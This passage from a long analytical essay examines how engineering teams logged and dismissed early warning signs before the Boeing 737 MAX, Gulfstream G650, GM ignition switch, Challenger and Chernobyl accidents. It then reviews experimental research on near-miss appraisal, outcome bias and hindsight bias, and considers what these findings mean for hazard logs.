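In December 2015 the engineer, who was also an authorised representative, had already asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. The question of faulty readings came up again two days after the flight. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if it received them, but it kept operating on both accident flights.

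On 16 June another engineer asked whether the squawk was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague replied four days later, "I don't think it is safety". The colleague's one exception was that a pilot might fight MCAS and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

At a review meeting on 22 June, the participants agreed to address the squawk with a small change that raised the angle at which MCAS came on. They called this an easy fix and saw no real violation of a requirement. They separately discussed what would happen if a sensor failed and reported a falsely high angle or speed. They decided that this called for no redesign, reasoning that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting and that MCAS would be "small in comparison". Because all the changes were minimal, they planned no further flight tests.

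The participants thus knew that a failed sensor could set off the stick shaker, and took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. However, the NTSB later found that several alarms at once can add to a crew's workload and make it harder to choose the right procedure. It also found that neither Boeing's analysis nor its simulator tests had examined this effect.

The Lion Air crash closely fits the engineer's exception. The stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered each movement, though the last few only partly. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, cut off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The procedure could therefore work, but not as reliably as Boeing had assumed.

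Hindsight can make the engineer's remark look more prophetic than it was. In June 2016 the engineer was discussing a test flight on which the aircraft had remained controllable. It is fairer to criticise Boeing for not running another test when it already had grounds for one. MCAS had recently become more powerful, at least two engineers had asked about faulty sensors, and the coordination sheet recorded a slow response as catastrophic. Boeing issued a new version of that sheet 13 days after the meeting and kept the warning in it. A simulator run with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms would have directly tested the reasoning at the meeting.

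### What Boeing and the FAA replied

Boeing told the House committee that its technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation, and had decided against a redesign because crews could manage the problem with well-understood techniques. It also said it had told the FAA and foreign regulators about the final design many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in certification flights.

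The committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications with the FAA included the new operating range, but argues that they gave MCAS little emphasis. It quotes the transport department's Inspector General, who found that Boeing's early briefings contained limited information and presented MCAS as a modification of an existing trim system, so FAA engineers did not examine it in detail. The JATR independently concluded that the FAA had inadequate awareness of MCAS and could not assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it. These sources do not establish complete concealment, because the FAA knew that MCAS existed and had seen it operate. But the FAA lacked a full account of the system's design and the test result that most clearly challenged Boeing's assumption about pilots.

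Teal confirmed that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. He played down the simulator result, saying he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. That is true of the general hazard, but it omits the new finding that a trained test pilot had tried to intervene and been too slow. Asked whether the aircraft had been safe when the FAA approved it, Teal cited Boeing's process for designing and certifying it.

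In December 2018 Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS for the FAA and reported no process violation or non-compliance, although the review noted that Boeing had not reanalysed the redesigned system. An FAA office then drafted its own report, dated February 2019, which found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The FAA never finalised that report.

The NTSB partly supports this view of the rules. It found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, but criticised the guidance for allowing those assumptions without clear directions on multiple alarms. The JATR was less willing to call the aircraft compliant. It agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for approving the MAX as a version of an older aircraft. But the safety analyses were so fragmented that the panel found it hard to tell whether Boeing had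 fully demonstrated compliance, and it asked the FAA to re-examine three regulations.

The panel's chair also pointed out that a complex aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe, because regulators cannot foresee every interaction between systems. The House committee takes the absence of any recorded violation as proof that the regulatory system itself had failed. That conclusion is reasonable if Boeing and the FAA were right that the aircraft complied, but if they were wrong, the fault lay partly in how they applied the rules.

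### Would a mandatory log have helped?

Boeing recorded both observations and labelled the ten-second result a serious safety issue from the start. But it then treated the problem as under control because it assumed, without testing, that training and teamwork would make airline pilots quick enough. It apparently did not tell the FAA about the result.

Engineers decided that the squawk was not a safety matter, so it was left without a safety label. The related question about faulty sensors was closed on an untested assumption, as was the ten-second result. In its 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing cited the summary of the June 2016 meeting to justify treating repeated activation as no worse than a single activation. This reasoning did not appear in the formal certification records, so an FAA engineer who read the whole official file would not have found it.

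A hazard log like the American military's could have helped most with the simulator result. Boeing would have had to list pilot training as a safety measure and supply evidence that it worked. Removing MCAS from the manual should then have prompted someone to reopen the entry. Boeing could have answered that 737 pilots already learned how to handle a runaway stabiliser, whatever the cause, but it had not tested that claim with all the alarms sounding. Someone with sufficient authority would also have had to accept the remaining risk, which would have made it harder for the chief engineer to approve MCAS without knowing about the slow response.

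The military rules would also have given officials access to the entry, but they might not have read it or objected. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The agency at first kept approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated both in the last months before certification. The JATR found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was understaffed and that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical features. The panel also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

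Some officials who did learn the facts were not alarmed. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that the single sensor and the unassessed redesign had raised no serious concerns for him after the Lion Air crash, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. The FAA let the MAX keep flying until after the second crash. An official who shared Boeing's assumption about pilots could have read about the ten-second result in 2016 and accepted the risk.

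A hazard log would have helped less with the squawk, because someone first had to decide that it described a hazard. An independent reviewer might have been more useful for that decision than another form. The JATR recommended that manufacturers have safety staff who are separate from the design organisation and have the authority to influence the design. Before anyone closed the squawk, such a reviewer could have asked for evidence that MCAS would shut down if a sensor was faulty.

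Boeing's handling of a third fault is also a reason to be cautious about mandatory records. An alert meant to tell MAX pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing missed the fault in a July 2015 test and opened a problem report on it in August 2017, after the aircraft had entered service. One of Boeing's authorised representatives agreed to delay the software fix until 2020. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year after opening the report it gave Lion Air a manual that described a working alert. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. The problem report recorded the fault accurately, but Boeing still had to decide whether to repair it promptly and tell its customers.

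### The duty to disclose

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires companies that seek or hold approval for an airliner design to give the FAA safety-critical information. This includes the workings and possible failures of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and any failure the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. Companies must also report discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they already submitted. Congress added the duty to the statute on aircraft certificates with no expiry date.

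If this duty had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS and its increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It would also have had to disclose the failure in the wind-up turn, since it had rated that failure Hazardous even with a quick response. The squawk is less certain, because the Act covers the system's possible failures but the company still decides first whether an odd event on a test flight is evidence of one. In June 2016, Boeing's engineers thought the squawk was not evidence of a possible failure.

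## Accident inquiries in other test programmes

Boeing's staff wrote down both warnings about MCAS and then closed them based on assumptions they had not tested. Official inquiries into a business jet, a car, a space shuttle and a nuclear reactor found similar decisions. In all four cases, people had noticed the fault months or years before an outsider examined it.

### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a business jet still in flight testing, crashed during take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers. The crew had set the right engine to idle to simulate an engine failure. As the aircraft lifted off, the outer part of the right wing stalled, losing lift because it met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft rolled and the wingtip hit the runway. According to the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the same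 part of the wing had stalled on two earlier test flights, and Gulfstream had not recognised either stall.

In the first incident, on 16 November 2010, the pilot raised the nose about 3° further than planned, and the aircraft rolled 8° to the right just after lift-off. The other pilot pushed the nose down and they recovered. The crew repeated the test straight away without trouble. In an informal discussion, the team correctly agreed that the pilot had raised the nose too far, but nobody is known to have asked whether this had stalled the wing. Later that month the pilot showed colleagues a summary that included the steepest angle reached, and they didn't ask either.

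On 14 March 2011 a different pilot had the same 8° roll to the right. This time the pilots blamed a stall while still in the cockpit, and the engineer in charge of the take-off tests suspected one too. He and a senior test pilot then ruled out a stall because the recorded angle of attack was 11.5°, and they expected a stall near the ground only at 13° or more. They decided that the aircraft had slipped sideways, and that the roll had been worse because a device that damps such motion was switched off.

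| | November 2010 | March 2011 | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stall angle near the ground | 12.2° | 12.2° (the engineer used 13°) | 13.1° |
| Actual stall angle, from later analysis | 11.6° | 11° | 11.2° |
| Explanation at the time | Nose raised too far | Sideslip | – |

The engineer and the pilot had used the prediction to reject evidence against it. A roll at 11.5° could mean that the wing had not stalled, or that it had stalled sooner than Gulfstream expected. The NTSB found that the data from the two flights were enough to determine which. It also found that technical publications disagreed about how much lift a wing can produce close to the ground, which makes the original error easier to excuse than the failure to check the prediction.

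The unrecognised stalls also affected the stick shaker, the alarm meant to warn the crew of a stall. A week before the second roll, Gulfstream had raised its setting from 85 to 90 percent of the wing's usable range of angles, because warnings were spoiling some of the tests. The second roll reached about 86 percent, so the alarm would probably have sounded at the old setting. Ten days later, the engineer presented a revised estimate that put the stall angle even higher. On the accident flight, the alarm was set to sound at 12.3°, about 1° above the angle at which the wing actually stalled.

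Gulfstream's instruments had recorded both rolls in detail, but the company's main failure was to close each case on an untested assumption. It had a reporting system for safety problems in the design but no formal one for events during test flights. The director of flight test heard about the second roll only a few days before the crash, and the vice president in charge of the G650 said nobody had told him about either. After the crash, some senior staff still attributed the second roll to sideslip, while others thought the pilot had raised the nose too far. A written report with a single stated cause would probably have exposed that disagreement earlier.

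Gulfstream kept a hazard analysis for each risky test. After the first roll, it added a requirement that the pilot have recent practice or work up to the manoeuvre gradually. The analysis for take-offs with one engine idle did not list a stall at low altitude, even though Gulfstream aircraft had rolled in similar tests during two earlier programmes. The company added that hazard after the crash.

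The team explained a second observation in a similarly narrow way. The G650 kept exceeding its target speed at a height of 35 feet, which made the take-off longer than Gulfstream had promised customers. The team tried to fix this by changing how the pilots pulled on the controls. On the day of the accident, all 11 completed take-offs exceeded the target speed, by 4 to 12 knots. During a test in February, a pilot had mentioned raising the target speed instead, but the NTSB found that nobody had formally considered it. After the crash, Gulfstream raised the target for the accident conditions from 135 to 150 knots.

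The NTSB attributed these errors partly to pressure to certify the aircraft by the third quarter of 2011. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that the schedule had contributed. It did concede that an ambitious schedule might have made staff reluctant to challenge assumptions or point out odd behaviour in tests.

### General Motors' ignition switch

From the early 2000s General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position on the road and stop the engine. Owners of the Saturn Ion, the first model to have the switch, complained almost immediately, and complaints continued after GM put it in the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004. GM recalled the cars a decade later. Most of the reports came from owners rather than testers, but GM's engineers, like engineers in a test programme, had to decide whether the problem reported, a stalled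 engine, was a safety matter.

GM staff decided that the faulty ignition switch was not a safety problem. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), they reasoned that a driver who lost the engine and the power steering could still, with effort, steer the car to the side of the road. GM's board later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. In passages quoted by GM Authority (2014), a news site about the company, he wrote that staff had treated the switch as a matter of "customer convenience". They had not understood that when the switch left the "run" position and stopped the engine, the airbags would also fail to deploy in a crash.

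GM staff thus recorded the complaints under a label other than safety, and Valukas concluded that the problem received less attention as a result. The label also made cost a legitimate reason not to fix the switch, whereas cost would have been "immaterial" for a safety defect. An engineer who proposed a better switch had to show that sparing customers an annoyance was worth the money.

GM had a procedure that might have corrected the label. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one of GM's committees on changes to cars in production included engineers from across the vehicle, partly so that they would recognise when a problem in one system affected another. The committee considered the switch, but nobody connected it with the airbags. Later, according to Insurance Journal (2014), a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints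 by driving around a company parking lot. A short drive there could easily miss an intermittent fault, just as a single retest could miss one in the invented battery.

GM eventually identified at least 54 frontal crashes, with more than a dozen deaths, in which the ignition switch may have kept the airbags from deploying. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a safety consultancy's review of the case, notes press criticism that GM may have counted deaths too narrowly.

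Valukas's account should also be read with some caution, because he chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, pointed out that in May 2004 GM's own recall committees had approved a recall of two other models for stalling alone. It added that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case on whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. If the group is right, GM's engineers did not need to know about the airbags to label the complaints correctly. Better technical knowledge would have helped, but so would consistently using a category the company already had.

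### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in sections and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second meant as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

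After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. No recovered booster ever showed deeper damage in a joint of this type. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, assigned numbers to other flight anomalies in its problem-tracking system, but not to this damage. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight.

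Tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that pressure could bend the joint enough to stop the backup ring from sealing. They changed the joint's rating from "1R", for a part with a backup, to "1", for a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983. Several managers still believed the backup ring would work except in the worst combination of dimensions, and some tracking documents showed the old rating long afterwards.

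Thiokol filed a problem report when O-ring erosion appeared again in February 1984. In its entry on the problem the next month, Marshall concluded that it was "not a constraint to future launches", because the calculated maximum erosion was 90 thousandths of an inch and a ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed in the laboratory. The margin between the two figures was less than 6 percent, and the calculation assumed that the ring would seal before the gas began to erode it.

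A flight in April 1985 proved that assumption wrong. The primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed. It lost 171 thousandths of an inch to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas then eroded the backup ring. Marshall responded in July by imposing a "launch constraint", defined in writing as an open problem that held up launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

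Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for every later flight. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest observations at the pre-launch review and checking that they were within past experience. The written definition required grounds to believe that erosion would not happen, but Mulloy's reading allowed erosion no worse than the damage NASA already accepted.

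The constraint covered only the nozzle joint and not the joints between booster sections, one of which failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints was also suspect.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problem reports. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, sent 17 reasons for closing the O-ring reports, some of which were tests the company had not yet run. When the commission asked why he had proposed closure while his colleagues were still looking for a solution, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall staff entered the problem as closed. The entry, which appears in hearing evidence published by the Rogers Commission, cites Thiokol's plan from the previous August for improving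 the seals. A plan would not have been enough to close the problem under the British guidance on hazard logs.

Mulloy said that he had rejected the closure and that the people who ran the tracking system had entered it by mistake. The closure mattered because a quality representative normally reminded the managers reviewing each launch of the problems still open. For Challenger's last flight, the representative did not remind them about the O-rings.

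NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, but Marshall apparently did not. Jesse Moore, who headed the final review before launch, did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived the constraint, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In the O-ring case, then, an observation was missing from the tracking system, a label understated the danger, a problem was closed without a repair, and a warning was not passed on. But Thiokol and Marshall did not conceal the problem entirely. In August 1985 they briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of erosion and told officials there that it was safe to keep flying.

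The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that staff followed the rules as they had come to interpret them. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Each time staff found damage, they analysed it and gave a technical reason for accepting it. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

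Mulloy's testimony fits her argument well. He waived the constraint openly within the review process and could explain why. He seems to have believed that this was what a constraint required. Her account is less convincing on the missing tracking number in 1981 and the failure to report the constraint to Houston, where Marshall departed from written requirements or its own normal practice. The commission put more weight on such failures. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

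The two explanations call for different remedies. A stricter reporting rule could have brought the constraint to Houston's attention. But it would have done little to change the minds of staff who thought "constraint" meant a subject for discussion, unless someone outside the group had asked them to justify that interpretation.

### Control rods in the RBMK reactor

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded on 26 April 1986. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which operators slow the chain reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Most rods had a section of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up until the absorber arrived. An emergency shutdown, or scram, could therefore increase the power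 at first. Engineers call this the positive scram effect.

Engineers measured this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has a translation of a letter reporting their results. They expressed the effect in units of β, the share of neutrons that a chain reaction releases with a delay. At an excess of one β, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second. Lowering 24 emergency rods together at first added 0.03β. A single manual-control rod added at most 0.01β. According to the letter, earlier measurements on reactors 3 and 4 at Chernobyl had found slightly smaller effects.

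The engineers had therefore recorded the hazard, measured it and reported it to another organisation. The effect they measured was small, but they measured it during start-up tests, not under the conditions at Chernobyl on the night of the accident. Its size depended on how power was distributed in the core and how the reactor was being run, and that night the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods.

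In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, an international advisory group reconsidered the causes. It concluded that the reactor's designers had told other plants about the effect and promised to correct it, but had not changed the rods by 1986. The precautions they recommended were also missing from the plants' operating instructions. The group thought this was because people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The designers had in effect treated the hazard as resolved on an untested assumption, and the operators didn't get the warning they needed.

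The reactor's designers, the plant's staff and the Soviet and Ukrainian governments all lobbied over who was responsible for the Chernobyl disaster. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group blamed the reactor's physics, the design of its control rods and the way the operators ran it. The operators had brought the reactor into a state that their procedures did not cover and that no independent safety body had investigated.

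It is also uncertain what part the rods played in starting the explosion. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the first power-surge alarms came three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button, which fits the positive scram effect. But it also describes a second view, that the power rose because the cooling pumps slowed and water began to boil at the bottom of the core. The 1983 measurements are therefore good evidence that the designers left a known hazard in place, but weaker evidence that this hazard set off the accident.

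### What accident inquiries cannot count

Investigators can show that people misjudged a particular entry, but because they start from an accident, they can't show how often entries judged minor stay harmless.

Suppose a test programme closes 1,000 entries as minor. Engineers have explained 50 of them wrongly, and one of those 50 leads to a crash. Investigators will examine that entry and find the wrong explanation. They would find the same thing in a programme with 200 wrong explanations and one crash, although a wrongly explained entry there would be only a quarter as likely to lead to a crash.

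Investigation takes time, so it matters how common harmless entries are. Apollo had more than 50,000 problems, and spending two extra working days on each would have taken one engineer about 450 years. Some of that time would have come from work on faults already known to be serious. The four accidents don't show that every test programme should investigate every oddity in depth.

Comparing similar entries within one programme offers a partial reply to this objection. The night before Challenger's launch, managers and engineers discussed whether cold weather would harm the O-rings. They compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both cold and warm conditions. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

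| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with damage to the joints between sections |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °F (17 °C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66 °F (19 °C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones is about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the same data. The damage could also have come from a change in early 1984, when NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty protecting the rings, and all four cold flights came later. But among the 15 flights after that change, the commission's list shows damage on all four cold ones and only two of the eleven warmer ones. The chance of such a split is still about 1 in 90. The joint temperature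 for Challenger's last launch was 31 °F, just below freezing.

Nearly all the figures in this comparison existed before Challenger crashed, so it tests the managers' judgement more fairly than the accident does. The same records also gave them little reason to take reassurance from past success. Seven flights had returned safely with damage to these joints, but seven successes would not be surprising even if such damage destroyed the shuttle one time in four. By the exact method used for the battery, the risk per damaged flight could plausibly have been as high as about 35 percent.

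Investigators at Gulfstream could compare the G650's rolls with two on earlier aircraft, the GIV and the GV. The GIV's wingtip struck the runway, and Gulfstream traced the cause to a stall close to the ground. The GV rolled more than 20° and landed hard, and the company wrote two reports that mainly blamed a crosswind. Because a roll just after lift-off did not always mean a stall, sideslip was a reasonable first guess for the G650, but Gulfstream had already shown that it could test such a guess.

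Gulfstream's chief test pilot suggested that the earlier rolls got more attention because the FAA was taking part in those flights. Those rolls also did more visible harm, whereas the G650 flew away undamaged both times. Experiments on near misses have examined whether people judge a decision by its outcome. Gulfstream's four rolls are not enough to separate the effect of the outcome from that of the FAA's presence, because the FAA took part in both earlier flights and each involved a bad landing or a damaged wingtip.

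GM's 2004 recall over stalling allows a similar comparison and also involved a regulator. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM agreed to the recall only after a long dispute with the federal road safety agency. Outside pressure may thus have led both companies to take a familiar symptom more seriously. However, regulators are also more likely to be involved when a problem is already serious, and the Center chose this example to criticise GM.

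A stronger study would compare all the stalls or rolls in a given period, including those that did not lead to an accident. The O-ring comparison came close because NASA recovered the boosters and examined the joints after every flight except the fourth, whose boosters sank. The commission still counted that flight among those with no damage.

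## Experiments on judging near misses

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a harmless ending by giving people the same account of a decision, changing only the outcome, and comparing their judgements. Gulfstream's four rolls could not show this effect.

### A near miss rated as a success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failed mission. They gave the manager clearly different ratings after a failure, but similar ratings after a success and a near miss, even though luck had saved the near-miss mission.

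Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near miss changes what people do next. In one experiment, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a final paragraph describing a near miss. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. The researchers think this is because a near miss lowers the risk people feel, even when the risk they could calculate from the data stays the same.

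Dillon and her colleagues later found the same pattern with natural hazards. According to a press release on Newswise, people who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. In a second study, people who had experienced a near miss were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The effect appeared among the general public and among people from the fields of risk analysis and natural disasters, so knowing about risk in general does not seem to prevent it.

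It can be rational to feel somewhat safer after a near miss. Suppose the battery team thinks an overheated cell starts a fire either half the time or one time in twenty, and considers both equally likely. A hot cell without a fire makes the lower figure nearly twice as likely as the higher one. But the event also shows that cells do overheat. If the team had considered overheating rates of one in 1,000 hours and one in 100,000 hours equally likely, one hot cell in 400 hours makes the higher rate about 67 times as likely as the lower. Together, the two findings raise the expected rate of fires by almost half, from about one in 7,200 hours to one in 5,000. An engineer who considered only that the pack survived would lower the estimate instead of raising it.

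### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as "chance-dependent good outcomes". This definition is narrower than the usual one in safety work because it excludes disasters that someone averts through a last-minute effort. The G650's first roll, which ended when the other pilot pushed the nose down, would not clearly qualify.

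The experiments used hazards such as an approaching hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. This effect weakened when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and they were more willing to take precautions.

The wording of a log entry could plausibly have a similar influence. "Cell 14 warm, recovered" describes a disaster that did not occur. "Cell 14 reached 71 °C, 11 °C above its limit, and cooled for unknown reasons" is just as accurate but draws attention to how close the cell came to catching fire. It would be useful to add a field where the engineer records whether a designed protection, a person's intervention or chance prevented the harm. The engineer would have to give evidence before crediting the design.

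Wording would not affect everyone equally. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how far a person tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. Scores helped predict how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree about the same entry partly because of temperament, which is one argument for having a second person rate it.

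All these near-miss experiments are limited as evidence about test programmes. The tasks were mostly short scenarios with little at stake, and participants decided alone, whereas test teams usually discuss an oddity. In an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, the near-miss researchers leave to further research the question of which view would prevail in a group if some members had experienced near misses as signs of resilience and others as signs of vulnerability. The studies of 2008, the insurance and evacuation work, and the 2012 experiments also share authors, so they support one another less strongly than independent replications would.

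### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a physician chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 percent of patients. The man survived in one version of the case and died in another.

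The students rated each decision from 3, for clearly correct, to −3, for inexcusable. Across the matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.7 points higher on average when it turned out well. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

The original study had only 20 participants, so the size of the effect was very uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people after publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis. Each person saw only one ending. The effect was larger than in the original. The gap between the two endings was about 1.1 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.8 when the patient had.

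The table gives average ratings from both papers. In the gamble, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the result, so the raters had no reason to suspect that he had known something they did not.

| Decision | Participants | Scale | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery (Baron and Hershey) | 20 | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
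| Physician chooses heart surgery (Aiyer and colleagues) | 345 | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Man chooses the gamble over a sure $200 | 40 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Physician orders no X-ray, second experiment | 41 | −30 to 30 | −1.0 | −9.3 |
| Physician orders no X-ray, fourth experiment | 29 | −30 to 30 | −10.5 | −11.0 |

The X-ray case most resembles closing a log entry without further investigation. A woman had a 5 percent chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance was at least 20 percent. A positive X-ray would have raised the chance only to about 17 percent, so the test could not have changed the treatment. In the second experiment, participants judged the physician much more harshly if the woman turned out to have cancer, but in the fourth, the outcome made almost no difference. Outcome bias is therefore less well established for decisions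 not to investigate than for decisions to act. But in both experiments, people on average rated the physician's correct decision not to order the X-ray as wrong. Reviewers may similarly blame a team for skipping a test that would not have been useful.

Aiyer and colleagues also found that most of their participants thought outcomes *should* count, with average scores above 4 on a five-point scale, so they judged by results partly on principle and partly by mistake. The 44 participants who disagreed still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The replication used a single scenario, and because every group knew the outcome, it can't show whether success raises a rating or failure lowers it.

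Outcomes deserve some weight when the record is poor. Suppose one in ten decisions to close an entry is careless, and that an accident follows 5 percent of careless closures but 1 percent of careful ones. After an accident, the chance that the closure was careless rises from 10 percent to about 36 percent. The accident is a good reason to investigate the decision, though on these figures the team is still more likely to have been careful. Baron and Hershey accept such inferences when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a log gives the evidence and reasoning in full, a reviewer has less need to infer them from the outcome.

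The same bias can make engineers more lenient when they discuss a strange reading, because they usually know that the test ended safely. It can make accident investigators more severe later, because they know that people died.

### Remembering what seemed likely

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. It distorts judgments of how probable an event was, while outcome bias can appear even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

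Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, 367 students read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some received no ending, while others read one of four possible endings, which Fischhoff presented as true whether or not it was. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

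Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons. In every one, people who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and it made no difference that most of the endings were false.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point relevance scale, one class rated this sentence 5.8 after reading of a British victory, 4.1 after a Gurkha victory and 4.3 with no ending. A crash can likewise change which old problem reports seem important.

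In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than people who had not been told it. In the third, 94 students guessed the estimates of people who had not known the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Telling a reviewer to disregard the accident may therefore achieve little, although research on how people judge auditors' negligence offers more support for such instructions.

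Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the bias in 890 people, with an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failure from 2024, but the description is so similar to that of the Brazilian study that both may refer to the same data. Many other kinds of study support hindsight bias, so these failures don't refute it, but they make it unsafe to assume that every reviewer adds ten points to the probability of an accident.

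People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. An engineer interviewed two years after a test could therefore give an honest but inaccurate account of how worried she had been.

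### Rating before the outcome is known

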